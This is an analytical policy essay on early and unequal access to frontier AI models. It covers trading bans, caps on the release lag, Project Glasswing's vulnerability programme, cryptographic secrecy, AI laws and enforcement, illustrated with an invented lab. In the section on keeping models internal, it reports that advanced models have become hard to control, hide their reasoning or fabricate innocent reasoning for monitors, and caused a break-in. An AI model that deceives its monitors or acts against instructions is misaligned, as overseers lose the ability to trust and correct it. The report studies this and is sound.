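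The proposal depends on whether findings about small models also hold for large ones. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers planted a hidden harmful behaviour in several models and developed a correction on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, the correction reduced the rate of the behaviour from nearly 100% to under 5%. That is encouraging, but frontier models are far larger, and Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours may appear only at full scale.

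Analog models would also come too late to help with an access gap. The lab has one to three months after releasing the large model to release the small one, so in the invented case the public would get the small model between August and October, after the gap had closed. A drafter could instead count those months from the first internal use. Researchers could then study an analog of the restricted model in the spring, but it would be too weak to help them keep up with the lab's staff.

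### Matching remedies to channels

No single remedy covers all the ways in which early access brings profit or power.

| Channel | First choice | Worth adding | Does little |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trading or betting on news about a model | Trading ban with pre-clearance | Public notice; return of profits | Limits on partners' use of the model |
| Trading on a model's analysis of public facts | Limits in access contracts | Cap on the lag; return of profits | Public notice |
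| Finding flaws, inventions or proofs first | Usually none | Published terms, if partners' rivals want access | Trading ban |
| Competing with one's own customers | Ban on misusing customers' data | Neutrality rule; cap on the lag | Priced access |
| Selling exclusive access | Published terms | Minimum number of buyers | Auction to the highest bidder |
| Using the best model to build the next one | Public notice and equal access for auditors | Cap on the lag | Limits on partners |
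| Regulators and auditors falling behind | Equal access for them | Public notice | Windfall clause |
| A government choosing who gets access | Published terms that also bind the government | Public list of holders | Trading ban |
| One company earning a large share of world income | Tax or windfall clause | International sharing of the money | Section 16(b) |

The remedies for political power are weaker than those for profit. Notices and audits let outsiders see that a lab is gaining a lead, but somebody still has to act on that information. A cap on the lag would do more than notices to slow the growth of that lead, but it is also the remedy a lab with a large lead would have the most reason to resist.

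### A package for the invented lab

A sensible package for this lab would combine seven measures: the trading ban, public notice, contract limits, published admission terms, return of profits, the three-month cap and equal access for auditors. It would leave out priced access, which does not reduce the harm, and the windfall clause, which would not apply. It would let the lab launch its bookkeeping application before developers can buy the model, since customers benefit from it.

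Suppose nine of the ten employees obey the trading ban, and each bank's trading desk breaks its contract in one month out of four. The table adds the measures one at a time. Public notice has no row because it barely changes these figures, but the cap depends on it, since without notice outsiders would not know when the three months began.

| Measure added | Employees' trading gains | Ordinary traders' losses to bank desks | Developers' lost sales | Auditors' work, in people without AI | Flaws repaired before public release |
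| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $1.8m | $12.0m | $18m | 30 | 984 |
| Trading ban with pre-clearance | $0.2m | $12.0m | $18m | 30 | 984 |
| Contract limits | $0.2m | $3.0m | $18m | 30 | 984 |
| Published admission terms | $0.2m | $10.1m | $18m | 30 | 1,181 |
| Return of profits, with named users and logs | $0.2m | $4.7m | $18m | 30 | 1,181 |
| Three-month cap | $0.2m | $2.4m | $9m | 40 | 1,050 |
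| Equal access for auditors | $0.2m | $2.4m | $9m | 56 | 1,050 |

The fourth row shows a conflict between two good rules. With one bank, 75% of months pass without a trading desk misusing the model, but with ten equally careful banks under 6% do, because all ten desks have to behave in the same month. Ordinary traders lose nearly as much to one cheating desk as to two, so admitting nine more banks raises their losses from $3 million to roughly $10.1 million. Losses would stay at $3 million only if each desk broke its contract in just under 3% of months instead of 25%.

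The lab should therefore tighten the limits before it admits more banks. It could give access only to named members of each security team, have a reviewer check the logs, and make any bank that misuses its access pay back the resulting profits. The table assumes that these measures reduce each bank's misuse to 5% of months. If they had no effect, ordinary traders would lose about $5.1 million even with the three-month cap.

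The cap is the hardest part to judge. It halves the remaining trading losses and the developers' lost sales, and it reduces the speed advantage of the lab's staff over users of the public model from 1.9 times to 1.4. But it also leaves 131 more flaws unrepaired when attackers can first buy the model. A regulator would have good reason to extend the deadline if a single one of those flaws could cost a bank $10 million, but not if most of them were trivial.

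## When withholding a model is justified

The strongest reason against equal access is that some capabilities do more harm when everyone has them. In the invented case, the three-month cap left 131 more software flaws open on the day attackers could first buy the model.

Each additional informed trader in Kyle's model reduces the public's loss, but each additional attacker with access to an AI model increases it. Suppose one user in 1,000 would use the AI model to break into other people's computers. The chance of having at least one attacker is about 5% with 50 users and 18% with 200. With 200,000 users there would be about 200 attackers, each of whom would need only one unrepaired flaw.

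But honest users repair flaws, and wider access lets more of them do so. The argument therefore supports giving defenders access first, for as long as they are making repairs, but not shutting people out permanently or keeping a model from an accountant because a hacker might misuse it.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Glasswing put this argument into practice. In April Anthropic offered its first 50 or so partners up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview. It also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

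Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how the company chose the roughly 150 organisations from more than 15 countries that it added in June. A successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It also expected that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools.

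In October, Anthropic said the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The figure came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times greater.

It is much harder to find out how many of these flaws anyone has fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own software quietly, so outsiders can check only the flaws in open-source software. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of those flaws in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Its count differs widely from the one that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported three weeks later.

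| Open-source flaws counted | Number | Fixed | Share fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers by May 22 | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| All findings in Anthropic's ledger, as VulnCheck counted them in early November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |
| Flaws in 680 projects, as EconoTimes reported on November 30 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

VulnCheck's total is probably too broad a base, because it includes 1,654 duplicates, 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn, and presumably many that nobody had verified. But even by the most favourable count, more than 85% of the flaws were still open. The flaws had become easy to find, but people still had to spend time checking and repairing them, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

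Restricting a model for longer protects people only if somebody repairs flaws during the delay. In the invented case, partners repaired half of the remaining flaws every month. But VulnCheck counted just 15 new fixes in the ledger in about two months. At that pace, another month's delay would give time to fix seven or eight open-source flaws. Paying maintainers might therefore protect the public more than withholding the model for longer.

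### Safer or merely later

Whether the organisations left out were safer depends on whose software they used. A hospital outside the programme that used Firefox and Windows, for example, would have received Mozilla's repairs through ordinary updates, without needing the model. Microsoft's repairs came more slowly than the company wanted; ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes it struggling to keep up. If the hospital also had its own appointment system, no partner was examining that code, so for that software the programme only delayed the hospital's access to the model.

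It could not apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program until October 6, six months after the launch. The release of Fable 5 in June hardly helped, because its safeguards passed security requests to a weaker model. But outsiders could still fix flaws with the models on sale. In three weeks, Claude Security customers used a public model to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in code they controlled.

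A security patch can also expose people who are slow to install it, because attackers can compare the new version of a program with the old one and see what changed. So far, there is little sign of this happening on a large scale. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. But nobody can tell how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April.

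In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. Only three months later, on September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed its "critical" threshold for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI also restricted Astra at first. But if a rival had released such a model without safeguards, the hospital would have faced attackers with a tool it had never been able to use on its own systems. Both labs and more than 100 other companies had warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)).

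In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of publishing details. If he is right about the other models, the restriction protected nobody, because attackers could have used one of those instead. Mozilla's results and the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that Mythos Preview was a real advance when it came out. But Schneier's complaint about evidence is fair, since a lab that wants to withhold a model should have to show that models already available don't pose the same danger.

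### Deadlines for disclosing software flaws

Security researchers have long had to decide whom to tell about a flaw. In coordinated disclosure, they tell the software's maker first and the public later. Anthropic follows a convention in which the finder publishes after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix is available, whichever is sooner. A flaw found on March 1 would become public on May 30, or around May 5 if the maker released a fix on March 21.

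The 90-day delay gives the maker time to write a fix and users time to install it. The deadline stops the maker from leaving customers exposed indefinitely to avoid expense or embarrassment. Anthropic plans to shorten the period to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, which is sensible because an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw long before 90 days are up.

For flaws that were still unrepaired in April, Anthropic also published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can confirm that the two match. A lab could use hashes in the same way to prove later what it knew about a model's dangers when it decided to withhold the model.

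An access rule can copy the deadline more easily than the reason for it. A flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has installed the repair, but a model can keep finding new flaws in new software. If a lab could withhold a model until nothing was left to repair, it would never have to release it. The exception therefore needs to expire on a set date, whether or not the repairs are finished, with an option to renew it.

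### The dispute over cryptographic weaknesses

The 90-day convention works poorly for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep data private. A software maker can fix a programming error with an update, but if the mathematics is weak, everyone who relies on it has to switch to another method, which can take years.

Anthropic published its first findings of this kind in July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world was just moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum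 computers, and could still change its plans.

Later findings did affect cryptography in use. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the new post-quantum standards. They planned to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

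The government had also asked for a pause in the research itself. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, cites two people who said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused at the NSA's request. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) was less sure that all three had. The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for such work and a first look at any significant finding. Altman thinks the government is entitled to decide who sees what. One of Reuters' sources warned that some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to see their own work.

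Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts secrecy about dangerous findings but opposes slowing the research. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so less testing would leave everyone less certain which ciphers are safe. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

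The pause is hardest to defend if other countries are close behind. Reuters' sources said it had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause used up about two thirds of the lead in this field. The best argument for the pause is that no one can steal a discovery the labs haven't made, and intelligence officials feared that China would steal the labs' work. But this protects the public only until somebody else makes the same discovery.

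The case for keeping the findings secret is stronger, because people can switch to safer cryptography without knowing how the attack works. This meant the authorities could issue a warning and keep the method secret, as they did on December 2. The warning did not say which standards were affected, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how people filled the gap with rumours that banks were days or weeks from disaster. If the warning had named the standards, organisations would have known which systems to replace first, but attackers would also have known where to look.

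Anyone who had known the secret for months could also have profited by betting against Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography and fell sharply in price after the announcement. There is no evidence that anyone did, but a lab that withholds such a finding needs a trading ban from the day its researchers discover it.

### Keeping future models inside the lab

In November, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to withhold entire models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debate. Some want to keep future frontier models for internal use and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. They worry less about malicious customers than about the models themselves,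 which have become hard to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models seem to hide their reasoning or make up an innocent version of it for the people monitoring them.

A spokesperson for Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In this view, the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of a model. The recent break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, supports this view, since the models responsible were unreleased and no customer had access to them.

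Internal-only use reduces the risk of misuse. Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff and ten million customers, and one person in 1,000 in either group would misuse its new model. Keeping the model internal denies access to about 10,000 people who would misuse it and leaves five with access.

But limiting a model to five people also shuts out everyone who could have used an equally good model to defend against those five, compete with the lab or check its claims. If one of the five is the chief executive, the danger may be greater than if thousands of customers had access, because others could then use the same model to resist any who misused it. The restriction therefore concentrates power even as it lowers the risk of misuse. It also doesn't protect against a model that acts against instructions. Such a model may be more dangerous inside the lab, where staff let it work on the company's own code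 and computers.

### Six tests for an exception

An exception for dangerous models has to allow something like Glasswing without letting a lab withhold any model it likes by calling it dangerous. The draft exception below is inferred from these cases, and no lab or regulator has adopted it.

A lab may withhold a model, or some of its capabilities, if it names a serious hazard, restricts no more than that hazard requires, and gives outsiders access based on need rather than commercial ties. Its permission to withhold ends on a published date unless an outside reviewer renews it. Neither the lab nor its partners may profit from the delay.

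| Test | Project Glasswing | An internal-only model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named hazard | Passes | Fails if the lab says only that the model is too powerful |
| Narrowest restriction | Probably passes | Passes only if neither safeguards nor vetted access would be enough |
| Admission by need | Partly passes | Fails, unless no outsider could use the model safely |
| Expiry date | Fails | Fails unless the lab sets one |
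| Outside review | Partly passes | Fails unless reviewers can use the model themselves |
| No profit from the delay | Partly passes | Fails if the lab uses the model for products or to build its successor |

Glasswing does best on the first two. Anthropic named the hazard and gave examples of flaws that software makers had already repaired. It withheld the whole model at first, but in May it thought no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release. Since June the restriction has covered mainly the dangerous subjects, though it may still be too broad for defenders. In one test of 50 security tasks, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked 46 even for users with Defense Access, and none for those with Red Team Access. That is reasonable if most of the tasks were attacks, but a defender who needs to reproduce an attack may have to apply for Red Team Access.

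The criterion of 100 million people is a good measure of need, and a rejected applicant could argue about it. But Anthropic published it only for the organisations it added in June, and some of the original partners were also its investors and suppliers of computing power. The Federal Reserve, which had warned banks about the model, went without access for months. A reviewer could ask whether each member would have been admitted if it had never been a customer or investor.

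Glasswing had no end date. In June, Anthropic could have set one, such as December 2, based on its own forecast that rivals would catch up in six to twelve months. It could then have asked for an extension if repairs were going well. Permission to withhold a model should also end early if an equally capable model goes on sale without safeguards, because the restriction would then hinder only honest users.

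Six independent security firms checked flaws for Anthropic, and government institutes tested the model, but none of them decided whether the restriction should continue. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such work. The NSA has the skill to be the reviewer. VandeHei reports that it already examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". But as Leicht pointed out, an intelligence agency may prefer to exploit a flaw. A second reviewer without that interest should therefore take part and publish its reasons.

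On profit, the free credits count in Anthropic's favour. It planned to charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens afterwards, about three times what it now charges for Mythos 5.2, though this may reflect higher running costs. The partners are harder to judge. One bank used Mythos Preview to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, which was good, but its competitors could not have done the same. Anthropic could allow such uses and still ban trading.

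Whether a lab is justified in keeping a model internal depends mostly on the hazard. If the danger is that customers would use it to break into computers, the lab may be right to keep it from the public, but it could still admit vetted defenders, as Glasswing did. If the danger is that nobody can control the model, the lab's own staff shouldn't use it for ordinary work either. The narrowest restriction that addresses this hazard is to use the model only in isolated experiments. A lab that calls a model uncontrollable and then has it write the code for the next one fails the test, because its restriction leaves the main danger in place.

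The ban on profit is likely to meet the most resistance. Labs could say that it punishes caution, since a company can earn money from a dangerous model by releasing it but not by holding it back. This is a serious objection, because a rule that made withholding too expensive could lead to reckless releases. Labs should therefore be able to recover the cost of safety work and of supplying defenders. But the lab in the invented case took $3 million a month in sales away from developers who couldn't buy its model. If it can keep that money, it has a financial incentive to keep finding reasons to delay release.

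## Enforcing a rule on AI access

A lab that profits from withholding a model has a reason to break any rule against doing so. It can often break the rule unnoticed, since outsiders rarely learn much about a model they cannot buy. Enforcement therefore depends on what labs must report about the models they use themselves. Existing AI laws require some such reporting, but only about safety, and none limits how far ahead these models may be of those available to the public.

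### What existing laws require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, including the risk from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal risk assessments every quarter. A California Assembly analysis lists amendments that weakened an earlier version of the bill by removing these assessments from public disclosure, dropping contractors from the whistleblower protections and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to the legislature's digest of *SB 53*, the summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law, so a bank that a lab had turned away could not obtain them through a records request.

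New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has nearly the same rules on internal use as California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and makes large developers register with the state's Department of Financial Services. The European Union's AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, which probably includes most of a lab's internal models. But under the accompanying code of practice, a lab has to give regulators a detailed report on a model only when it puts the model on the market. Until then, regulators mostly receive a general description of the lab's safety procedures.

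*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, identifies three gaps in these laws. One is that it is often unclear when internal use starts to count. In California and New York, a lab must review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Forty researchers trying a model for a week is presumably not extensive use, and 4,000 employees using it every day surely is, but a lab with 400 users could argue either way.

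Another gap is that the laws are written as if a model stays much the same between reviews, whereas a lab can change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, but the company decides which changes are large enough to report. A company that ignored every change of less than 5% could make 20 improvements of 1% each and end up with a model 22% better without reporting anything. The European code requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, which is better than a fixed date, but the lab still judges what is material.

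The last gap is that regulators do not know what to ask for. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model parameters. But the department would first have to know that the developer had a model worth examining, and outsiders see no sign of a model that is used only inside the company. Officials can learn from New York's register which companies to ask, but not which models those companies are using.

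*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more positive about SB 53. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design their own safeguards and the government checks their claims. Illinois has adopted a similar approach. But Kwon and Casper point out that California receives only summaries and cannot independently check them. The Carnegie report also recommends that the state strengthen its evaluation system.

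### The accord, the review framework and the bills

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December they agreed on dates. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

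The June executive order called for a government framework for reviewing models before release, and that framework has itself led to a complaint about unequal access. Officials finished it on August 1 and previewed it to selected technology companies. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) says they generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, 28 organisations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked the president to publish it. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may have to stay secret, but warns that sharing the rest only with the largest companies could entrench them. This resembles selective disclosure, except that the favoured companies get early knowledge of the rules rather than of market news. A company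 that knows how the government will test its model can prepare, while a small competitor may find out only when the test delays its release.

The government's own 30-day head start could have been longer. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

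The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, presents the act entirely as a safety measure, but limiting capability growth could also stop a lab's lead from compounding. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, labs would have until September 2028.

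The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If a lab may use the model itself while it waits, the approval requirement could lengthen the lag that an access rule is meant to shorten. The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version, as described in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office, would let the commerce secretary suspend even the internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and would require a yearly report on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry.

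| Rule | Status | Does it reach internal models? | Does it address unequal access? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State laws | Yes, through confidential summaries | No, only safety |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Law with a voluntary code | Probably, but mostly through general descriptions | No, only safety |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Depends on the standards due in January | No, only safety |
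| Federal review framework | Voluntary and unpublished | Apparently only before release to outsiders | It adds to it, by giving some a head start |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, through tests before internal use | Only indirectly, by limiting the pace |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Mainly at release | No, and it could lengthen the lag |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | In emergencies, in the July version | No, only safety |

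### How a breach would come to light

The most useful record would show who had access to which model and when. The Market Abuse Regulation already requires European companies to keep a similar list of everyone with access to inside information, including the date and time each person got it. Stix and colleagues recommend that labs set several levels of access to their internal models, based on what each employee needs, and have a dedicated team enforce them. A lab that did this would already have most of the record.

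A usage log shows what people did with the model. It could reveal that a security team had used the model on company accounts, or that a lab had used a model for research two months before the date it reported. But the lab keeps the log and could alter it to hide its own breach. To guard against that suspicion, the lab could give an outside auditor a cryptographic hash of each day's log, as Anthropic does with its descriptions of unrepaired flaws.

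Trade surveillance works best around release dates. American market regulators routinely check who traded before a major announcement and ask the company which of those people knew about it. With an AI release, they would have to start from the other companies whose shares moved. If shares in a bookkeeping software company fell by 15% on the day of a release, regulators could check whether anyone who had shorted them was on the lab's register. This would catch the ten employees in the invented case if they traded in their own names, but not an employee who told a friend or bet from an anonymous cryptocurrency wallet.

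Whistleblowers may be the only source of evidence when the records are false. SB 53 mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed a partner trading with the model would probably not qualify, and the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in successful cases worth more than $1 million, so a case that recovered the bank's $12 million would bring an award of $1.2 million to $3.6 million. But those awards are for reporting breaches of securities law, and trading on public facts, as the bank did, generally isn't one. An access rule would need its own whistleblower protections and, ideally, its own awards.

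Auditors can test whether these records agree. For example, they could compare the reported date of first use with computing bills, or interview staff about which model they actually use. Kwon and Casper suggest continuous logging, regular inspections and automated monitoring as alternatives to a single review before release. However, more intensive oversight costs more, and there is a shortage of people who can interpret the findings.

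### Matching an access log to trades

No securities regulator appears to have published a method for comparing AI usage logs with trades, so the following example is an inference from ordinary insider trading investigations. Suppose that only the bank's security team may use the lab's unreleased model, and an independent reviewer wants to know whether anyone has been helping the trading desk. The lab gives her the time of each request, the user and any listed company named in it, but not the text. The bank gives her the desk's trades. Three entries stand out:

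| Time | Source | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, 10:12 | Access log | A member of the security team names a maker of water pumps in a request |
| Monday, 11:05 | Trading records | The desk sells 500,000 of the pump maker's shares short at $50 |
| Thursday, 8:30 | Public news | The company announces a recall, and its shares fall to $46 |

The bank has made $2 million, but a busy desk trades many shares, and one match could easily be a coincidence. So the reviewer looks at all 50 requests from the past six months that named a listed company with no connection to the bank's software. Before the bank had the model, the desk opened a large position in any given such company in about 2% of two-day periods. If the requests and trades were unrelated, she would expect about one of the 50 requests to be followed within two days by a large trade in the same company, but she finds six. If each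 request had an independent 2% chance of a match, six or more matches would occur only about once in 2,000 times.

This still isn't proof. If she ran the same check on 200 partners who all obeyed the rule, there would be a 9% chance that at least one looked this suspicious. The security team and the desk might also have reacted to the same news, such as a report that hackers had broken into a company. She should exclude any request that followed public news about the company before asking for the text of the rest. If the request on Monday asked the model to analyse safety complaints about pumps, the bank would have a lot to explain. This order also protects the bank's secrets, because the reviewer reads only a handful of requests.

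A careful trader could avoid detection by waiting three weeks before each trade, or by giving the model 4,000 documents without naming any company. Waiting would at least make the model less profitable, since other investors might make the same discovery in the meantime. The reviewer would need a random sample of full requests to catch those that name no company.

### Ways around the rule

The easiest way for a lab to evade the rule is to call a new model an update. If the rule required notice of any model that scores at least one point higher than its predecessor on a capability index, a lab could make seven updates of 0.6 points each without giving notice. The sign of this is a score that keeps rising while the model's name stays the same. To prevent it, the rule should compare each version with the last one the lab reported. The second update would then require notice, because the total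 gain would be 1.2 points.

A lab could also split one model into separate products for, say, programming, chemistry and finance, each too narrow to count as a frontier model. An auditor could check for this, because the products would share a training run or most of their parameters. Labs sometimes have good reasons for selling a model in several forms, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, so the rule should allow the products but apply its thresholds to the underlying model and to the best result the products achieve together.

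Access can also pass through affiliates. A lab barred from giving a restricted model to a trading firm could buy 30% of the firm and describe its traders as internal users. A bank could share its security team's accounts with a subsidiary. Signs of this include requests from an organisation that isn't on the register, and an affiliate whose trading profits jump soon after its parent gets the model. The register should list every organisation whose staff or software can use the model, regardless of who owns it, and contract limits should cover them all.

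Disclosure can be accurate but useless. A competitor or auditor would learn nothing from a notice that a lab "uses advanced models in research, with appropriate safeguards." The law firm ZwillGen explains that SB 53 lets developers redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. Some redaction is reasonable, but an outsider should still be able to work out from a notice roughly how many months ahead the lab is. It is also a warning sign if a lab publishes nearly identical text every quarter while its public models improve rapidly.

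Finally, developers might stop telling outsiders anything, and a rule that applies only to models shared with outsiders would encourage this. The signs would be fewer published test scores, shorter reports and outside testers losing access to the newest model. The 90-day public notice should therefore be a standard form, signed by an executive, that labs must file even if nothing has changed. A missing form would then be a breach even if officials had not discovered the model.

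### Who could enforce it

| Enforcer | Best evidence | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Securities regulator | Trading records and company filings | Can recover trading profits | Has no say over who gets a model |
| Competition authority | Contracts and internal emails | Can order a dominant company to change its conduct | Slow, and usually has to prove market power |
| AI regulator | Internal models and test results, if the law allows | Could run the register and judge safety exceptions | Congress has not yet created one with these powers |
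| The lab, through contracts and private audit | Usage logs | Can cut off a partner the same day | Cannot be trusted to police itself |

A securities regulator is the obvious choice to enforce the trading ban, but the SEC has brought few cases and imposed small fines under Regulation FD, which suggests that enforcement would have only a modest effect. A competition authority fits best when a lab refuses to supply a rival of one of its favoured customers, although a three-year case would do little to remedy a three-month delay in access.

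An AI regulator could enforce public notice and the cap on the lag, because somebody has to judge whether two models are equally capable and whether a delay for safety is justified. It might side with the labs too often, since an agency responsible for safety will get more blame for a dangerous release than for an unnecessary delay. The Department of Financial Services, which New York chose to run its register, already supervises many banks and insurers, so it may be better placed than California's emergency office to notice when a bank gains from a model that its competitors cannot get.

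Penalties for breaking the rule must be large enough to deter labs. In the invented case, the lab takes $18 million in sales from developers who can't buy its model. If it has a one in ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $180 million to make the breach unprofitable on average. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would be a minor business expense. Kwon and Casper suggest fines in proportion to revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what their internal systems can do. They also mention blocking a company's public releases until its internal use complies. That might work for a safety rule, but under an access rule it would punish the public and extend the lab's lead. A regulator should instead suspend the lab's own use of the model, or require its release if it is safe enough.

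Contracts and private audits are the weakest option against a lab but the quickest to arrange. The six signatories of the White House accord are due to have auditors by the end of December and control standards a month later. They could include an access register in those standards without waiting for Congress, and ask the auditors to check it against computing bills and usage logs. Because the auditors would work for the companies they were checking, the companies should agree in advance to publish any breach the auditors find.
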